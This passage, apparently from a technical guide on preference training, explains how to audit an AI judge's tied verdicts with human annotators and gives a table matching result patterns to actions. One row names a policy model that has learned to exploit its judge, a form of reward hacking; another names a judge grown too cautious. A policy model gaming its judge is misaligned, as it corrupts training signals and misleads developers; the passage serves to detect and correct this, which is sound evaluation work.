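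Human audits are the best check on whether tied responses are equal. Annotators should see a random mix of tied and decisive pairs without the judge's verdicts, and should be able to answer "equal" or "cannot judge". If they agree on a winner as often for the tied pairs as for the decisive ones, the judge's ties don't indicate that the responses are closer in quality. If annotators must instead pick a winner, three who guess will all pick the same response 25 percent of the time, so unanimous choices on 60 of 100 tied pairs would be strong evidence that the judge missed differences the annotators could see.

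The annotators need checking too. Repeating some pairs shows which annotators give unstable answers, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that stable answers don't prove that people understood the task. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently but judge the wrong quality. If most annotators answer "cannot judge" for a pair, that pair needs an expert.

### From results to action

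The table below combines these checks into actions. The actions are inferred from the evidence and have not been tested as a protocol in preference training. Before using the table, the developer should count refusals and unreadable outputs separately. One debate system in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* recorded unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for A, which would have hidden them from anyone who looked only at ties.

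| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors and new test pairs are unchanged, and human annotators call most tied pairs equal | The responses have become closer | Keep the pairs as ties, with a loss that allows them |
| Anchors and new test pairs are unchanged, but forced choices on tied pairs lean only slightly towards one response, and annotators lean the same way | The gap is small and the judge is unsure | Weight the pairs down or use soft labels |
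| Anchors are unchanged, but annotators cannot judge many tied pairs, or experts find clear winners | The pairs are too hard for this judge | Escalate them to a stronger judge or an expert |
| Anchors tie more often, decisive accuracy holds or rises, and forced choices on the tied anchors are mostly right | The judge or its instruction has become too cautious | Repair the prompt, then judge the tied pairs again |
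| Scores collapse onto one value, but lists of defects or direct comparisons still separate good responses from bad | The scoring format has failed | Repair the prompt or switch to direct comparison; replace the judge if this fails |
| Anchors tie more often, decisive accuracy falls, and forced choices are close to guessing | The judge has lost sensitivity | Replace the judge and recheck all verdicts since the last good anchor test |
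| Old anchors are unchanged, but the judge misses known flaws in the policy's current responses | The policy has learned to exploit the judge | Stop training on its verdicts, including decisive ones, and replace the judge |
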